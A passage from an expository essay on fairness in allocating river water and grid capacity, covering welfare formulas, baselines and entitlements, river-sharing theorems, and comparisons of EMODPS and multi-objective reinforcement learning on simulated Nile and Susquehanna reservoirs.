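Suppose 100 units of water are divided between user A, who gains 3 per unit, and user B, who gains 1 per unit. If A gets a units and B gets b, the sum of their gains is 3a + b. Maximizing this sum gives A all the water, because each unit adds more with A. The Nash product, 3a × b, is largest when each user gets 50 units, and the factor of 3 doesn't affect that split. The worst-off rule maximizes the smaller gain, so A gets 25 units, B gets 75, and both gain 75.

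Maximizing the sum produces such a lopsided allocation here because each additional unit is worth as much to a user as the one before. In the two-region river example, where the value of water fell as a region received more, maximizing the sum gave each region half.

In this example, a formula with an inequality term jumps from one extreme to the other. A gets everything if γ is below 0.5, and the split is 25 to 75 if γ is above it. The split changes more smoothly under α-fairness, the family of formulas that Mao and colleagues used for storm repairs. *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (2025) uses it to move between efficiency and equality. Setting α to 0 gives the sum, 1 gives the Nash product, and very large values approach the worst-off rule. Here, α = 0.5 gives A 75 units and α = 2 gives A about 37. Except at α = 1, the designer needs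 a common scale for the users' gains and a meaningful zero, and many operators don't have both.

### What users gain by lying

Suppose B reports a value of 4 instead of 1. Maximizing the sum then gives B everything, and the true total gain falls from 300 to 100. Maximizing the Nash product still gives each user 50 units.

Under the worst-off rule, the exaggeration reduces B's share from 75 units to 43, because B now appears to benefit a lot from a little water. Reporting a value of 0.5 would instead raise B's share to 86. An operator who asks users what water is worth to them should therefore expect them to overstate its value under the sum and understate it under the worst-off rule.

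Under the Nash product, a user can still gain by lying about its baseline, although lying about scale doesn't help. Suppose B falsely claims that the first 40 units only keep its trees alive and shouldn't count as a gain. The product becomes 3a × (b − 40), and maximizing it raises B's share from 50 to 70.

Hall and colleagues suggest using measurements instead of users' reports, since users can't misreport what a meter records. The measurement must rank outcomes as the users' true costs would. They argue that exported power can do this for homes with solar panels under the Nash product, if the baseline is no exports. An exported kilowatt-hour may be worth more to one home than to another, but such differences don't change how the Nash product ranks outcomes. Metering doesn't remove the incentive to cheat, however, since a farm has a reason to pump more this year if this year's pumping determines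 its future share.

### Water rights as exponents

A designer can use the exponents in the Nash product to treat users differently. Shilov and colleagues apply this to irrigation, where farmers often own water rights of different sizes. They set each farmer's exponent wⱼ equal to the farmer's rights. Farmer j receives xⱼ units, each worth vⱼ, and the total supply is X.

Maximizing a product is the same as maximizing its logarithm, so the controller maximizes

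Σ wⱼ log(vⱼxⱼ), subject to Σ xⱼ = X

At the best division, moving a little water from one farmer to another can't improve the total. The slope wⱼ/xⱼ must therefore be the same number, λ, for every farmer, which means that xⱼ = wⱼ/λ. These shares have to add up to X, so

xⱼ = X · wⱼ / Σ wₖ

Each farmer's share of the water equals their share of the rights. If A holds four times as many rights as B, A gets 80 of the 100 units. The allocation doesn't depend on the values vⱼ, so the operator never has to ask for them.

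Many irrigation systems already divide water this way, and the derivation justifies the practice without appealing to custom. It depends on the assumptions that a farmer's last unit of water is worth as much as the first and that the baseline is no water at all, which leaves out what farmers have already spent on the season. It also takes the rights as given, so if a family unfairly acquired most of the rights on a river a century ago, the formula will still give that family most of the water.

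### Where the political choice comes back

Comparability is partly a matter of fact, such as whether anyone has measured crop losses, but Shilov and colleagues accept that it can also be a deliberate decision, guided by politics and public sentiment. In their traffic example, a planner could treat an hour's delay as equally bad for everyone, since everyone has 24 hours in a day. Or the planner could say that people with long commutes chose larger houses over shorter trips, so their delays aren't comparable with other people's. Both views are reasonable, and they lead to different formulas. Designers can use the argument to identify which assumption they are making, but not to choose between them.

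The easiest way to put users' interests on a common scale is to measure them in money. The European power market adds up gains in euros, and *The effects of fair allocation principles on energy system model designs* (2024) describes efficiency as the usual core principle in energy modelling, although it often leads to unequal distributions. How much people will pay depends on their income as well as their need. If a poor household can pay $2 for a cubic metre of water for cooking and washing, and a hotel will pay $5 for the same amount to fill its pool, a controller that maximises the total dollar value will send the water to the hotel. A designer could give the household's dollars more weight, but someone would have to decide how much more.

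The Nash product has the opposite weakness. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) argues for using it more widely but concedes that it disregards many differences between users in one-off allocations. If A needed drinking water worth 100 per unit and B watered a golf course for a gain of 1 per unit, maximizing the Nash product would still give each of them 50 units.

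A simulation of Karachi's water supply shows how much the allocation depends on the exponents. In *Ensuring Water Justice and Achieving Sustainable Development Goals in Megacities*, Janjua, Reardon-Smith and colleagues (2025) guarantee each of the city's seven districts a survival minimum of 47 litres per person per day and divide the rest with a Nash product. The table gives the share of demand met in three districts in 2040, assuming the city gets new supplies, fixes leaks and uses less water per person.

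| | Karachi East | Karachi Central | Keemari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same share of demand for every district | about 85% | about 85% | about 85% |
| Nash product, equal exponents | 62% | 73% | 100% |
| Nash product, larger exponents for poorer districts | 96% | 62% | 92% |

Equal exponents count each district as one user regardless of how many people live there, so every district gets roughly the same volume above its minimum, unless it needs less. Karachi East had almost 4 million residents in 2023 and Keemari about 2 million, so people in Karachi East do much worse than people in Keemari. Exponents proportional to population would give every district the same share again, because the minimum and the demand are both set per person. Janjua and colleagues also tried exponents that favour districts with smaller households, but these changed the results for Karachi East and Karachi Central by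 only one percentage point.

The poverty exponents shift water from Karachi Central, where about 10 percent of people are poor, to Karachi East, where 23 percent are. But a poor family in Karachi Central then gets less water because its neighbours are better off. A city council might still prefer this division, and should probably vote on it. In the code, the choice would appear only as seven numbers, such as 0.249 and 0.111.

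A better formula would help only if the operator followed it. In 2008, seven of Karachi's towns received 30 to 57 percent of their quota, while some wealthy and influential areas received more than their quota.

### Minimums and priorities instead of weights

A designer can guarantee a minimum as a hard constraint, as the Karachi model does, instead of weighing some users' interests against others'. The constraint protects users no matter how little weight the objective gives them, but only up to the minimum, as with the fish below Conowingo Dam.

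A hard minimum can also become impossible to meet. Karachi's survival minimum took about 946,000 of the 3 million cubic metres available each day in 2023, which left most of the supply for other uses. If a drought cut the supply below the total of all the minimums, the formula would have no solution. The software would then stop or break one of the limits, and users wouldn't know beforehand which one. A designer who uses hard minimums therefore needs a rule for reducing them when supply is too low.

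With strict priority, the controller serves one user fully before it gives the next one anything. In *Adaptive (re)operations facilitate environmental flow maintenance downstream of multi-purpose reservoirs*, Sunil, Singh and Molakala (2024) simulated two such orders for Nagarjuna Sagar, a large reservoir on the Krishna River in southern India. The regional rule supplies farms and cities first, then the turbines, then the river's minimum flow. The alternative puts the minimum flow first. Conventional optimization software searched for the best policies under each order, and those policies gave these ranges.

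| | Farms and cities first | River first |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time the river gets its minimum flow | 63–80% | 86–99% |
| Average yearly shortage for farms and cities (million m³) | 18–340 | 47–1,063 |
| Hydropower (GWh a year) | 3,408–3,650 | 3,452–3,703 |

Sunil and colleagues conclude that putting the river first can protect it without significant compromises elsewhere. Their best river-first policy supports this, meeting the minimum flow 99 percent of the time with an average shortage of only 47 million cubic metres. But the typical result was much worse for farms and cities, whose median shortage rose from 60 million to 709 million cubic metres.

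The order of priority matters most in dry years. Sunil and colleagues chose one policy from each set and ran it on the recorded inflows for 1968 to 1983. The average shortages were almost identical, but in 1972, the driest of those years, the shortage was 2,253 million cubic metres under the river-first policy and 1,123 million under the policy that put farms and cities first. The two policies also ran the turbines differently. The river-first policy released no water for power until the reservoir held 2,000 million cubic metres, which kept the water level high. A similar turbine rule might also help the river under the existing order of priority.

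Strict priority breaks the continuity axiom because the smallest unmet need of the top-ranked user takes precedence over any loss to users below. Users therefore have a strong reason to argue about the size of the top claim. In the simulation, the minimum flow for the river was 30 percent of the average yearly flow, or 10,164 million cubic metres a year. Under the Indian environment ministry's standard, it would be only 2,174 million. With the river given first priority, raising the minimum to 80 percent of average flow increased the median shortage to 2,402 million cubic metres a year.

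de Carvalho and colleagues describe softer rules for local power grids. Some set upper and lower limits on each user's share. Others follow the most efficient plan until the gap between users passes a threshold, then switch to a fairer one. A threshold is easy to explain to customers, but when the gap is close to it, a passing cloud could switch the plan.

### How the rules perform on the same system

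Matt, Shilov and Bolognani (2026), in *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment*, tested six rules for limiting solar power on a simulated grid with five customers, based on a neighbourhood in Walenstadt, Switzerland. At midday, both the sum and the Nash product led to very unequal cuts that depended on a customer's electrical distance from the substation. The Nash product divided the 100 units of water equally but not the solar cuts, because exports from distant homes raise the voltage more, whereas a unit of water used up the same supply whether A or B got it.

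The other four rules were versions of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives every user a guaranteed minimum plus the same fraction of the gap between that minimum and the most the user could claim without sharing. In one version, the minimum is zero and the maximum is everything a customer's panels can generate. In another, the minimum is the customer's own consumption, so the rule can cut only exports.

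Matt and colleagues prefer the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution partly because maximising the Nash product can leave a user worse off when the grid improves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two homes can each export 7.5 kilowatts. After an upgrade, they can export either 7.7 kilowatts each, or 10 from the first home and 7 from the second. The Nash product is larger for the unequal option (10 × 7 = 70, compared with 7.7 × 7.7 = 59.29), so the second home exports less than before the upgrade. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both homes 7.7.

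The two papers, both co-written by Shilov, complicate the argument that the formula is determined by whether users' gains can be compared. Both assume that they can't be, but they arrive at different formulas because the Nash product uses one reference point for each user and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution uses two.

*Fairness for distribution network hosting capacity* (2025) compared several rules for deciding how much solar power customers could connect to four local networks. As in the example of three homes with solar panels, equal shares reduced the total, because the connection point with the tightest voltage limit restricted how much everyone else could connect.

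*Distributive Justice in Multi-Objective Optimization* (Znabei, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues, 2024) made a similar comparison for water, using a simulation of the Nile in Ethiopia, Sudan and Egypt. Maximizing the total improved overall performance, an egalitarian objective produced a wider variety of policies, and giving priority to the worse-off sharpened the trade-offs. *Operationalizing equity in multipurpose water systems* (Yang, Giuliani and Castelletti, 2023) studied the operation of a lake and found that adding an equity index could help recreation and the ecosystem, which the current operation doesn't explicitly consider. The results depended strongly on how the index combined the interests.

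A formula meant to protect certain users may still fail to protect them. Hall and colleagues simulated households with batteries on a small grid, controlled by software that plans some hours ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Total costs were 4 percent higher with the Nash product than with the sum, and 13 percent higher with the worst-off rule. When the researchers reduced the capacity of a line serving three households, the one with the largest load bore the biggest increase in cost. The worst-off rule, which should have protected that household, burdened it even more than the sum did.

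The formula applied to the households' costs in each plan, not to what they had paid by the end. In one plan under the worst-off rule, a household received no grid power in the first few hours and compensation later. Because the controller makes a new plan after every step, it can keep postponing the compensation, and the household may never receive it.

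## What is each user entitled to?

Whether a controller has harmed someone depends on what that person would otherwise have had, and people who share a river often disagree about this baseline. Research on this question is mostly theoretical and uses data from real rivers as examples. None of it involves a learned controller.

### Choosing a baseline

In the two-region example, a region gains 10x − 0.05x² million dollars from x units of water. Suppose the controller gives each region 50 of the river's 100 units. The table shows each region's gain or loss compared with five baselines, in millions of dollars. The shares for past use and legal rights are invented.

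| Baseline | Upstream's water | Downstream's water | Change for upstream | Change for downstream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural flow | 0 | 100 | +375 | −125 |
| Past use | 20 | 80 | +195 | −105 |
| Legal rights | 40 | 60 | +55 | −45 |
| Equal shares | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Upstream takes all it wants | 100 | 0 | −125 | +375 |

The same release can cost downstream users $125 million or give them $375 million, depending on the baseline, and each of the five baselines has problems. Natural flow suits the river's ecosystems, but it treats any upstream consumption as a harm. Past use protects people who built farms and cities around the water, but it also rewards whoever built first. Legal rights may come from a treaty that some users never signed, such as the 1959 agreement between Egypt and Sudan. Equal shares require someone to decide whether the shares should be equal per country or per person.

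The gaps are just as wide on a real river. *The geometric adjudication of water rights in international rivers* (Martínez and Moreno-Ternero, 2026) applies several rules to six Nile countries whose inflows total 103.9 billion cubic metres a year. These are the results for two of the countries, in billions of cubic metres.

| Rule | Ethiopia | Egypt |
|---|---|---|
| Each country keeps the water that arises on its territory | 52.6 | 0 |
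| Each country passes all its water to the last one | 0 | 103.9 |
| Each country shares its inflow equally with every country downstream | 17.5 | 31.2 |
| Recent withdrawals, scaled down to match the supply | 9.0 | 66.4 |

Egypt could never receive 103.9 billion cubic metres, because a lot of water evaporates on the way, especially in South Sudan's wetlands. The withdrawals are national totals and may count reused water more than once, so the last row is only a rough guide to what each country takes from the river.

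The equal-sharing rule doesn't produce equal amounts, because water that arises downstream can't flow back upstream. In *Fair allocation of riparian water rights* (2024), the same two economists give an example of four countries with inflows, from upstream to downstream, of 50, 30, 10 and 10. Sharing each inflow equally among the country where it arises and those downstream gives them 12.5, 22.5, 27.5 and 37.5.

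Martínez and Moreno-Ternero also found a rule that reproduces the Nile's actual division. Each country keeps its own percentage of the water available to it and passes on the rest, with Ethiopia keeping 17 percent and Uganda 2 percent. A rule with a separate percentage for each country could reproduce almost any division, so the match is not evidence that this one is fair.

### Paying for water along a river

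If users can pay each other, the question of who owns the water becomes separate from the question of who should use it. Ambec and Sprumont (2002), in *Sharing a River*, built the standard model of this. Users 1 to n sit along a river, with user 1 furthest upstream. The river picks up an inflow eᵢ at user i's location, and user i consumes xᵢ. Nobody can consume water that enters further down, so for every user j

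x₁ + … + xⱼ ≤ e₁ + … + eⱼ

User i's final gain is zᵢ = bᵢ(xᵢ) + tᵢ, where bᵢ(xᵢ) is the monetary benefit of receiving xᵢ units of water and tᵢ is the payment the user receives, or makes if it is negative. The payments add up to zero. Each extra unit of water is worth less to a user than the one before. The efficient allocation maximizes the sum of the benefits, and the payments then divide that sum among the users.

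There are two opposed legal doctrines for dividing shared water between states. Under absolute territorial sovereignty, a state may use all the water that arises on its territory, regardless of the effects downstream. This is also called the Harmon doctrine, after the US attorney general who defended it in an 1895 dispute with Mexico over the Rio Grande. Under unlimited territorial integrity, a state has a right to the undiminished flow from upstream.

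Ambec and Sprumont use sovereignty as a floor, so no group of users should end up with less than it could gain from its own inflows. They use territorial integrity as a ceiling on what a group should end up with, set at what it could gain if no one else took water from the river. Territorial integrity can't be a floor because several users would then have a right to the same water.

Their theorem is that exactly one division of the gains respects every floor and every ceiling. Let vⱼ be the most that the first j users could gain together from their own inflows, with v₀ = 0. Then

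zⱼ = vⱼ − vⱼ₋₁

Each user receives what its arrival adds to the total when users join in order from the source. Because nobody lives upstream of the first j users, the water they control is also all the water they could have if everyone else were absent. The minimum and maximum they can receive together are therefore both vⱼ. User 1 must get v₁, and users 1 and 2 together must get v₂, so user 2 gets v₂ − v₁. The same subtraction gives the share of each user farther downstream.

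This shows that no other division can work. Ambec and Sprumont also had to show that this division respects the limits for groups that don't start at the source. Users 3 and 4, for example, together receive v₄ − v₂. The first four users could always split into two pairs that each use their own inflows, so v₄ is at least v₂ plus what users 3 and 4 could gain alone. Users 3 and 4 therefore receive at least their floor. The ceiling holds because a new downstream user adds less to a large group than to a small one, where fewer others want the water.

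### Who pays in the two-region example

Suppose all 100 units of water originate in the upstream region, and that region is allowed to use all of them. It would gain 500 on its own, and the two regions can gain 750 together, so under the theorem upstream gets 500 and downstream gets 250. To reach this division, each region uses 50 units, which are worth 375 to it, and downstream pays upstream 125.

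If downstream instead has a right to the whole flow, upstream must buy its 50 units. Downstream would gain 500 from the full river and 375 from half of it, so upstream pays 125. The final gains are 250 upstream and 500 downstream, but each region still uses 50 units. *Independence Axioms for Water Allocation* (van den Brink, Estévez-Fernández and colleagues, 2011) develops this reversed case for any number of users.

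If upstream owns the water, it would accept no less than 125, and downstream would pay up to 375, the full value of its 50 units. The theorem gives the lowest payment because the ceiling stops upstream from getting more than the 500 it would have had alone. As van den Brink and colleagues point out, this gives upstream no reason to agree, since it does just as well by taking all the water. They describe another division, the upstream incremental solution, in which upstream keeps the whole benefit of cooperation. Here, downstream would pay 375, leaving upstream with a final gain of 750 and downstream with 0.

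Ambec and Ehlers (2006), in *Sharing a River among Satiable Countries*, call the theorem's division the only compromise between the two doctrines. In the two-region example, this compromise favors upstream, which keeps its full ownership rights, while territorial integrity only limits what it can charge. Downstream would get twice as much in the reversed case.

The payments can be very large compared with the benefit of cooperation. In Giuliani's model of the Zambezi, a joint plan raises revenue at Mozambique's Cahora Bassa dam by only slightly more than it costs the upstream operators. Mozambique would have to give those operators almost all its extra revenue if they have the right to run their dams as they like, but they would bear the loss if Mozambique has a right to the joint plan's releases.

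The water allocation stays the same under both kinds of ownership only because the model assumes that a payment doesn't change what water is worth to anyone. That assumption is reasonable for two governments when the payments are a small part of their budgets. But poor farmers may be unable to buy water they wouldn't have sold if they had owned it, and then ownership also affects who uses the water.

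A tax on upstream water use also needs an authority that can collect it. A national government can charge an upstream district, but *A Bilateral River Bargaining Problem with Negative Externality* (2019) warns that such a tax would be hard to apply on a river that crosses a national border.

### Users who can have enough water

Ambec and Sprumont assume that more water is always better. Ambec and Ehlers let each country have a satiation point, beyond which extra water does harm, for example through floods. A country that has enough lets the rest flow past, so two countries can trade across a third between them. The country in the middle may then get free water from a deal it didn't join.

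The theorem still holds if the countries outside a group act separately, but it can fail if they cooperate with each other. Ambec and Ehlers give an example with four countries, in which the second and third each have 4 units of water and would ideally have 5. If either refuses to join, the other three still find it worthwhile to send water past it, and it takes the unit it lacks. The four countries can gain 3,930 together, but the amounts they could each get by staying out add up to 3,936.5, so any agreement gives at least one country a reason to leave.

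### Droughts

An agreement may promise a fixed release for a fixed payment before anyone knows how much rain will fall. Suppose the upstream user owns the water and agrees to release 50 units a year. In a normal year, with 100 units in the river, the release costs the upstream user 125. If the flow drops to 90, the cost rises to 175 because the water given up is more valuable. With F units in the river, the cost is 625 − 5F.

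A payment of 125 therefore gives upstream a reason to break the agreement as soon as the flow falls below normal. A payment of 250, which splits the benefit of cooperation equally, holds until the flow falls to 75. A payment of 375 holds until the flow falls to 50, when upstream has nothing left for itself, but it leaves downstream no better off than without a deal. Ambec, Dinar and McKinney (2011), in *Fixed Water Sharing Agreements Sustainable to Drought*, prove more generally that, of all the divisions no group would reject in advance, the upstream incremental solution survives the worst droughts, and the theorem's division fails when flow drops at the source.

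Such failures happen in practice. The 1994 treaty between Israel and Jordan covers many kinds of shortage but, according to Ambec and colleagues, has no rule for sharing a prolonged, extreme one. During the drought of 1998–2000, Israel said it could not deliver Jordan's full allocation. An agreement could instead give each party a fixed percentage of whatever water arrives. Ambec and colleagues cite earlier work by Ansink and Ruijs, who found that proportional agreements withstand low flows better than agreements for fixed amounts.

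### When nobody can pay

Compensation can be in kind. The 1998 agreement to exchange water for energy on the Syr Darya in effect treats Kyrgyzstan as entitled to release water in winter, so others must compensate it for giving up those releases.

Some users, such as the fish below a dam, can't buy water. If the dam's owner is entitled to all of it, the fish depend on someone else to buy it for them.

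Without payments, the entitlement determines who gets the water. If upstream has a right to all 100 units in the two-region example, any release leaves it with less than its 500. A controller that respects this right must give upstream all the water, and 250 of the possible 750 is lost. The same amount is lost if downstream has the right to all the water.

van den Brink and colleagues examine a simpler case, in which every unit is worth the same to a user until its claim is met and nothing after that. Two of the four divisions they study then work without payments. One serves users in order from the source and the other serves them in order from the mouth. If two users each claim 60 of 100 units, the first order gives upstream 60 and downstream 40, and the second reverses the amounts. The total benefit is 100 both ways, so efficiency gives no reason to prefer either.

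### What the law says

International law rejects both extreme doctrines. The United Nations' *Convention on the Law of the Non-navigational Uses of International Watercourses* (1997), which entered into force in 2014, requires states to use a shared river equitably and reasonably. They must also take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm to other states on the river. McCaffrey, a law professor who wrote the UN's introduction to the treaty, describes it as a framework that states can adjust to each river.

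The two duties can conflict. Suppose upstream has long used 20 units and now wants 50. Downstream would lose 105 compared with past use and could call that significant harm. Upstream could reply that half the river is an equitable share. Under the convention, a state that causes harm must reduce it with due regard for equitable use and, where appropriate, discuss compensation. Many lawyers conclude that equitable use takes priority, so a downstream state may have to accept some loss.

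The convention lists factors for states to weigh when deciding what share is equitable, including population, economic needs, existing and potential uses, and available alternatives. It gives no formula for the share, so a designer has to choose the weights to turn this list into an objective.

The western United States has a much more definite rule for users within a state. Under prior appropriation, a user gains a right to a certain amount of water by putting it to use, and older rights come first in a shortage. Suppose a downstream city has a right to 60 units dating from 1900, and an upstream irrigation district has a right to 60 dating from 1950. In a year with 80 units, the district must let 60 flow past and can keep only 20. With the benefit function from the two-region example, the city and the district gain 600 in total, compared with 640 if each had 40. They could recover the difference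 by trading, if the law allows it.

A controller could apply this rule directly, since it is a strict order of priority. But the right lasts only as long as the use does, so a controller that saves water could weaken its owner's claim to it. The controller also needs accurate records. Martínez and Moreno-Ternero note that water rights are often ambiguous and costly to enforce, and that courts increasingly settle them for a whole river basin at once. A designer can use such a ruling as the baseline where one exists, but few international rivers have anything comparable.

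### What efficiency can't settle

A controller that maximizes the total gain gives each region 50 units under all five baselines in the first table. Measuring downstream's loss from natural flow instead of past use only changes the constant subtracted from the score, so the best release stays the same. The designer therefore can't infer from the efficient policy what each region was entitled to. Martinez, Moreno-Ternero and colleagues likewise find in *Challenges of Water Sharing* that existing research offers no clear standard for judging the allocations that countries negotiate.

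The baseline does affect the release if the controller must leave nobody worse off than under it and can't arrange payments. Past use then fixes the division at 20 and 80 units, for a total gain of 660, and legal rights fix it at 40 and 60, for a total gain of 740. Maximizing a Nash product measured from either baseline can't improve on that baseline's division, because one region can gain only if the other loses.

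More elaborate formulas also need the entitlement as an input. Öztürk's method in *Fair social orderings for the sharing of international rivers* calculates how much money, added to a user's entitlement, would leave that user as well off as a proposed allocation does. It ranks allocations by comparing their lowest amounts first. In the two-region example, if upstream is entitled to all 100 units, the best outcome is for downstream to pay upstream 250, which leaves each region 125 better off than its entitlement would. If downstream is entitled to all 100 units, upstream pays downstream 250.

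A designer can choose a baseline without noticing. If they compare a new controller with the dam's current operating rules because those rules are already in the simulator, past use becomes the baseline. Whoever has authority over the river, such as a legislature, a court or a joint commission, should choose the baseline, and the designer should record who chose it. For Ethiopia's new dam on the Blue Nile, the baseline would determine whether Ethiopia owes Egypt the extra water released in a drought or Egypt should pay for it.

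## Can the objectives be kept apart until people choose?

Combining users' objectives into a single score fixes the trade-off between them before anyone has seen what the controller will do. A designer can instead score each objective separately, search for many good policies and let people choose one after seeing the results. People still have to weigh one user's interests against another's. Most of the evidence comes from simulated rivers, and more of it concerns the search for policies than how people choose among them.

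### Why postpone the choice

*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) criticizes the usual way of combining objectives into a single reward. For a reservoir, an engineer penalizes floods and missed irrigation, rewards power output and trains a controller. If it behaves badly, the engineer adjusts these penalties and rewards, then retrains it. Because the engineer tries only a few combinations, the resulting policy may look acceptable but be far from the best. The engineer also has to guess what the decision-maker, such as a government, wants.

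Separate scores also make decisions easier to explain. An engineer can see that a different release would have reduced both power output and the irrigation shortage, and by how much, instead of seeing only that it would have scored three points lower overall. If people change their minds, the operator can switch to another policy without training a new controller.

### What a weighted sum can miss

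A policy is in the Pareto set if no other policy is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Suppose a dam has three possible policies, with hypothetical gains.

| Policy | Gain of the power company | Gain of the farms |
|---|---|---|
| Power first | 10 | 1 |
| Farms first | 1 | 10 |
| Shared | 4 | 4 |

All three policies belong to the Pareto set, since switching from any one to another makes somebody worse off. Suppose a controller maximizes a weighted sum, with weight w on power and 1 − w on farms. The shared policy scores 4 at every weight. The other two each score 5.5 at equal weights, and at any other weights one of them scores more. An engineer could therefore try every weight and never find the shared policy, although it is the best of the three under both the Nash product and the worst-off rule.

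The policies that are best for some choice of weights form the convex hull, and the shared policy is not one of them. One answer is to toss a coin between the two extreme policies, which gives each side 5.5 on average. That is better than the shared policy if both sides can save their gains from good years. But a run of the simulated Nile lasts 20 years, so a coin tossed at the start would leave one side with a poor result for the whole run.

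A single policy's average can hide a similar risk. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) gives the example of a policy that might drain a reservoir completely, which a decision-maker could reject however good its average. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023) points out that a Pareto set based on averages can also leave out the best policy for someone who cares about expected utility. A farmer whose orchard would die in one dry year may prefer a steady supply to one that is larger on average, but the set may not include a policy that provides it.

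### How EMODPS finds a set of policies

Water researchers have a method for keeping objectives apart until people choose, called evolutionary multi-objective direct policy search (EMODPS). Giuliani, Castelletti and colleagues developed it for reservoirs in *Curses, Tradeoffs, and Scalable Management* (2016). Sari's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Exploring Trade-offs in Reservoir Operations Through Many Objective Optimisation* (2022), applies it to four dams on the Nile.

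EMODPS starts with a release rule whose shape is flexible but whose numbers are still blank:

uₖ = αₖ + Σᵢ wₖᵢ φᵢ(z), where φᵢ(z) = exp[−Σⱼ (zⱼ − cⱼᵢ)² / bⱼᵢ²]

Here uₖ is the release from dam k, and z lists what the controller observes. In Sari's model, z has six entries: the storage in each of the four reservoirs, the previous month's inflow and the month of the year. Each φᵢ is a bump that is highest when the observations match its centre c, and b sets its width. Suppose a bump depends only on how full one reservoir is, with a centre of 0.8, a width of 0.2 and a weight of 0.6. The bump adds 0.6 to the release when the reservoir is 80 percent full, 0.22 when it is 60 percent full and almost nothing when it is 20 percent full. Sari uses ten bumps, so there are 164 numbers to choose.

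The software then simulates the river under one choice of numbers and records a score for each objective. A designer can test each rule on many inflow records, so that it doesn't look good just because of one lucky run of years. But Sari searched under only one baseline scenario, and Zatarain Salazar, Reed and colleagues (2016) used a single year of historical inflows for the Susquehanna in *A diagnostic assessment of evolutionary algorithms for multi-objective surface water reservoir control*.

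An evolutionary algorithm improves the numbers in the rule. It starts with many random versions of the rule, favours those that no other version beats on every objective, and combines and slightly alters them to make new ones. After 50,000 simulations, Sari had 340 policies. They are the best the search found, but nobody can be sure they are the true Pareto set. The choice of algorithm also matters. Zatarain Salazar and colleagues tested seven on the Susquehanna, and three performed best.

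Operators may not want to run a dam with 164 numbers that have no physical meaning. *Multiobjective Direct Policy Search Using Physically Based Operating Rules in Multireservoir Systems* (Ritter, Corzo and colleagues, 2020) applies the same kind of search to five reservoirs in Colombia, but with only 12 numbers, such as target water levels. The operating company runs these dams for revenue and treats the environment at most as a fixed constraint. Ritter and colleagues instead treated flood hazard and changes to the river's natural flow as objectives, alongside two measures of energy production. They accept that readable rules may perform worse than flexible ones, which seems a reasonable trade-off if operators will actually use the readable ones.

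### How reinforcement learning differs

EMODPS scores a rule by its totals at the end of a simulated run. Multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL) learns from a separate reward for each objective at every step, so it can identify which decisions helped which objectives. The river tests include three MORL algorithms.

GPI-LS trains policies for one set of weights after another and reuses what it has already learned. Because it relies on weighted sums, it cannot find a policy like the shared one in the example. PCN trains one neural network that takes a target for each objective and picks the actions most likely to reach those targets. It assumes a system without randomness, so it may work less well on a river, where flows are partly random. CapQL also trains one network, which takes the weights as an input. It rewards the controller for varying its actions, which in principle lets it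 find policies that a plain weighted sum misses.

### Results on the Nile and the Susquehanna

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Water Management* (Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2025) compared these algorithms with EMODPS on a simulated Nile with four dams and four objectives for Egypt, Sudan and Ethiopia. *MORL4Water* (Osika and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with more training and added the Susquehanna, with six objectives.

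They measured each set of policies mainly by its hypervolume. With two objectives, each policy covers a rectangle that stretches from a poor reference result to the policy's own scores. The hypervolume is the area the rectangles cover together. If the reference is zero for both users, the power-first and farms-first policies cover 10 units each and overlap by 1, for a total of 19. Adding the shared policy raises the total to 28. With four objectives, the rectangles become four-dimensional boxes.

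The table gives each method's hypervolume as a share of EMODPS's, with the average number of policies it found in brackets.

| | Nile, 2025 | Nile, 2026 | Susquehanna, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMODPS | 100% (327) | 100% (845) | 100% (969) |
| GPI-LS | 68% (41) | 90% (28) | 18% (90) |
| PCN | 10% (51) | 28% (52) | 0.2% (58) |
| CapQL | 1% (9) | 18% (31) | 3% (68) |

The two Nile figures for CapQL are calculated from the raw hypervolumes. The 2025 paper gives 10 to 11 percent in its text but 1 percent in its table, and the raw values support the table. The 2026 paper gives 20 percent, but its raw values give 18 percent.

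In the 2025 test, EMODPS trained for 20,000 simulations, or about 4.8 million simulated months if each was a full run, while the MORL algorithms trained for 200,000 months each. Osika and colleagues chose these amounts because the results had levelled off, but the 2026 test suggests that some of EMODPS's lead came from its extra training. When every method had 48 hours, GPI-LS nearly caught up on the Nile. GPI-LS can find only policies on the convex hull, so the policies it can't reach seem to add little hypervolume there.

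The hypervolume percentages may exaggerate the remaining gaps. If one set of policies falls 10 percent short of another on every objective, measured from the reference point, it has 66 percent of the other's hypervolume with four objectives and 53 percent with six. A uniform shortfall of about 25 percent would produce GPI-LS's 18 percent on the Susquehanna. That is still a poor result, but it doesn't mean users would get only a fifth of the benefit.

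Hypervolume can also reward policies that nobody wants. In the dam example, a policy that gave the power company 25 and the farms 0.8 would add 12 units to the original 19, compared with 9 for the shared policy.

Osika and colleagues therefore also calculated expected utility in the 2026 test, which is the average score of the best available policy for each of many possible sets of weights. CapQL scored 989 on the Susquehanna, close to EMODPS's 1,012, despite its tiny hypervolume. Plots of the policies showed that CapQL did well on every objective except recreation. An average over all weights can therefore be high even if boaters have no good policy to choose.

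The plots also showed that PCN had trouble keeping the water at the High Aswan Dam high enough, and that on the Susquehanna it found few good policies for recreation or for the river's minimum flow. On the same river, GPI-LS missed the best results for hydropower revenue and for the water supply of Baltimore, Chester and the nuclear plant. Each of these uses has its own objective, but a weak search can still leave out the best options for it before anyone chooses.

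The options people see can also depend on the random numbers that start the training. On the Nile, the sets of policies from two PCN runs were typically about twice as far apart as those from two EMODPS runs. A designer should at least combine several runs before presenting the options, and check that every objective has some policies that serve it well.

### Who chose the objectives

The Nile test builds on Sari's thesis, which identified six objectives from published research on the basin. The benchmark keeps four of them. For Egypt and Sudan, it keeps the measures of overall shortages but drops the measures of how bad shortages get in the worst months.

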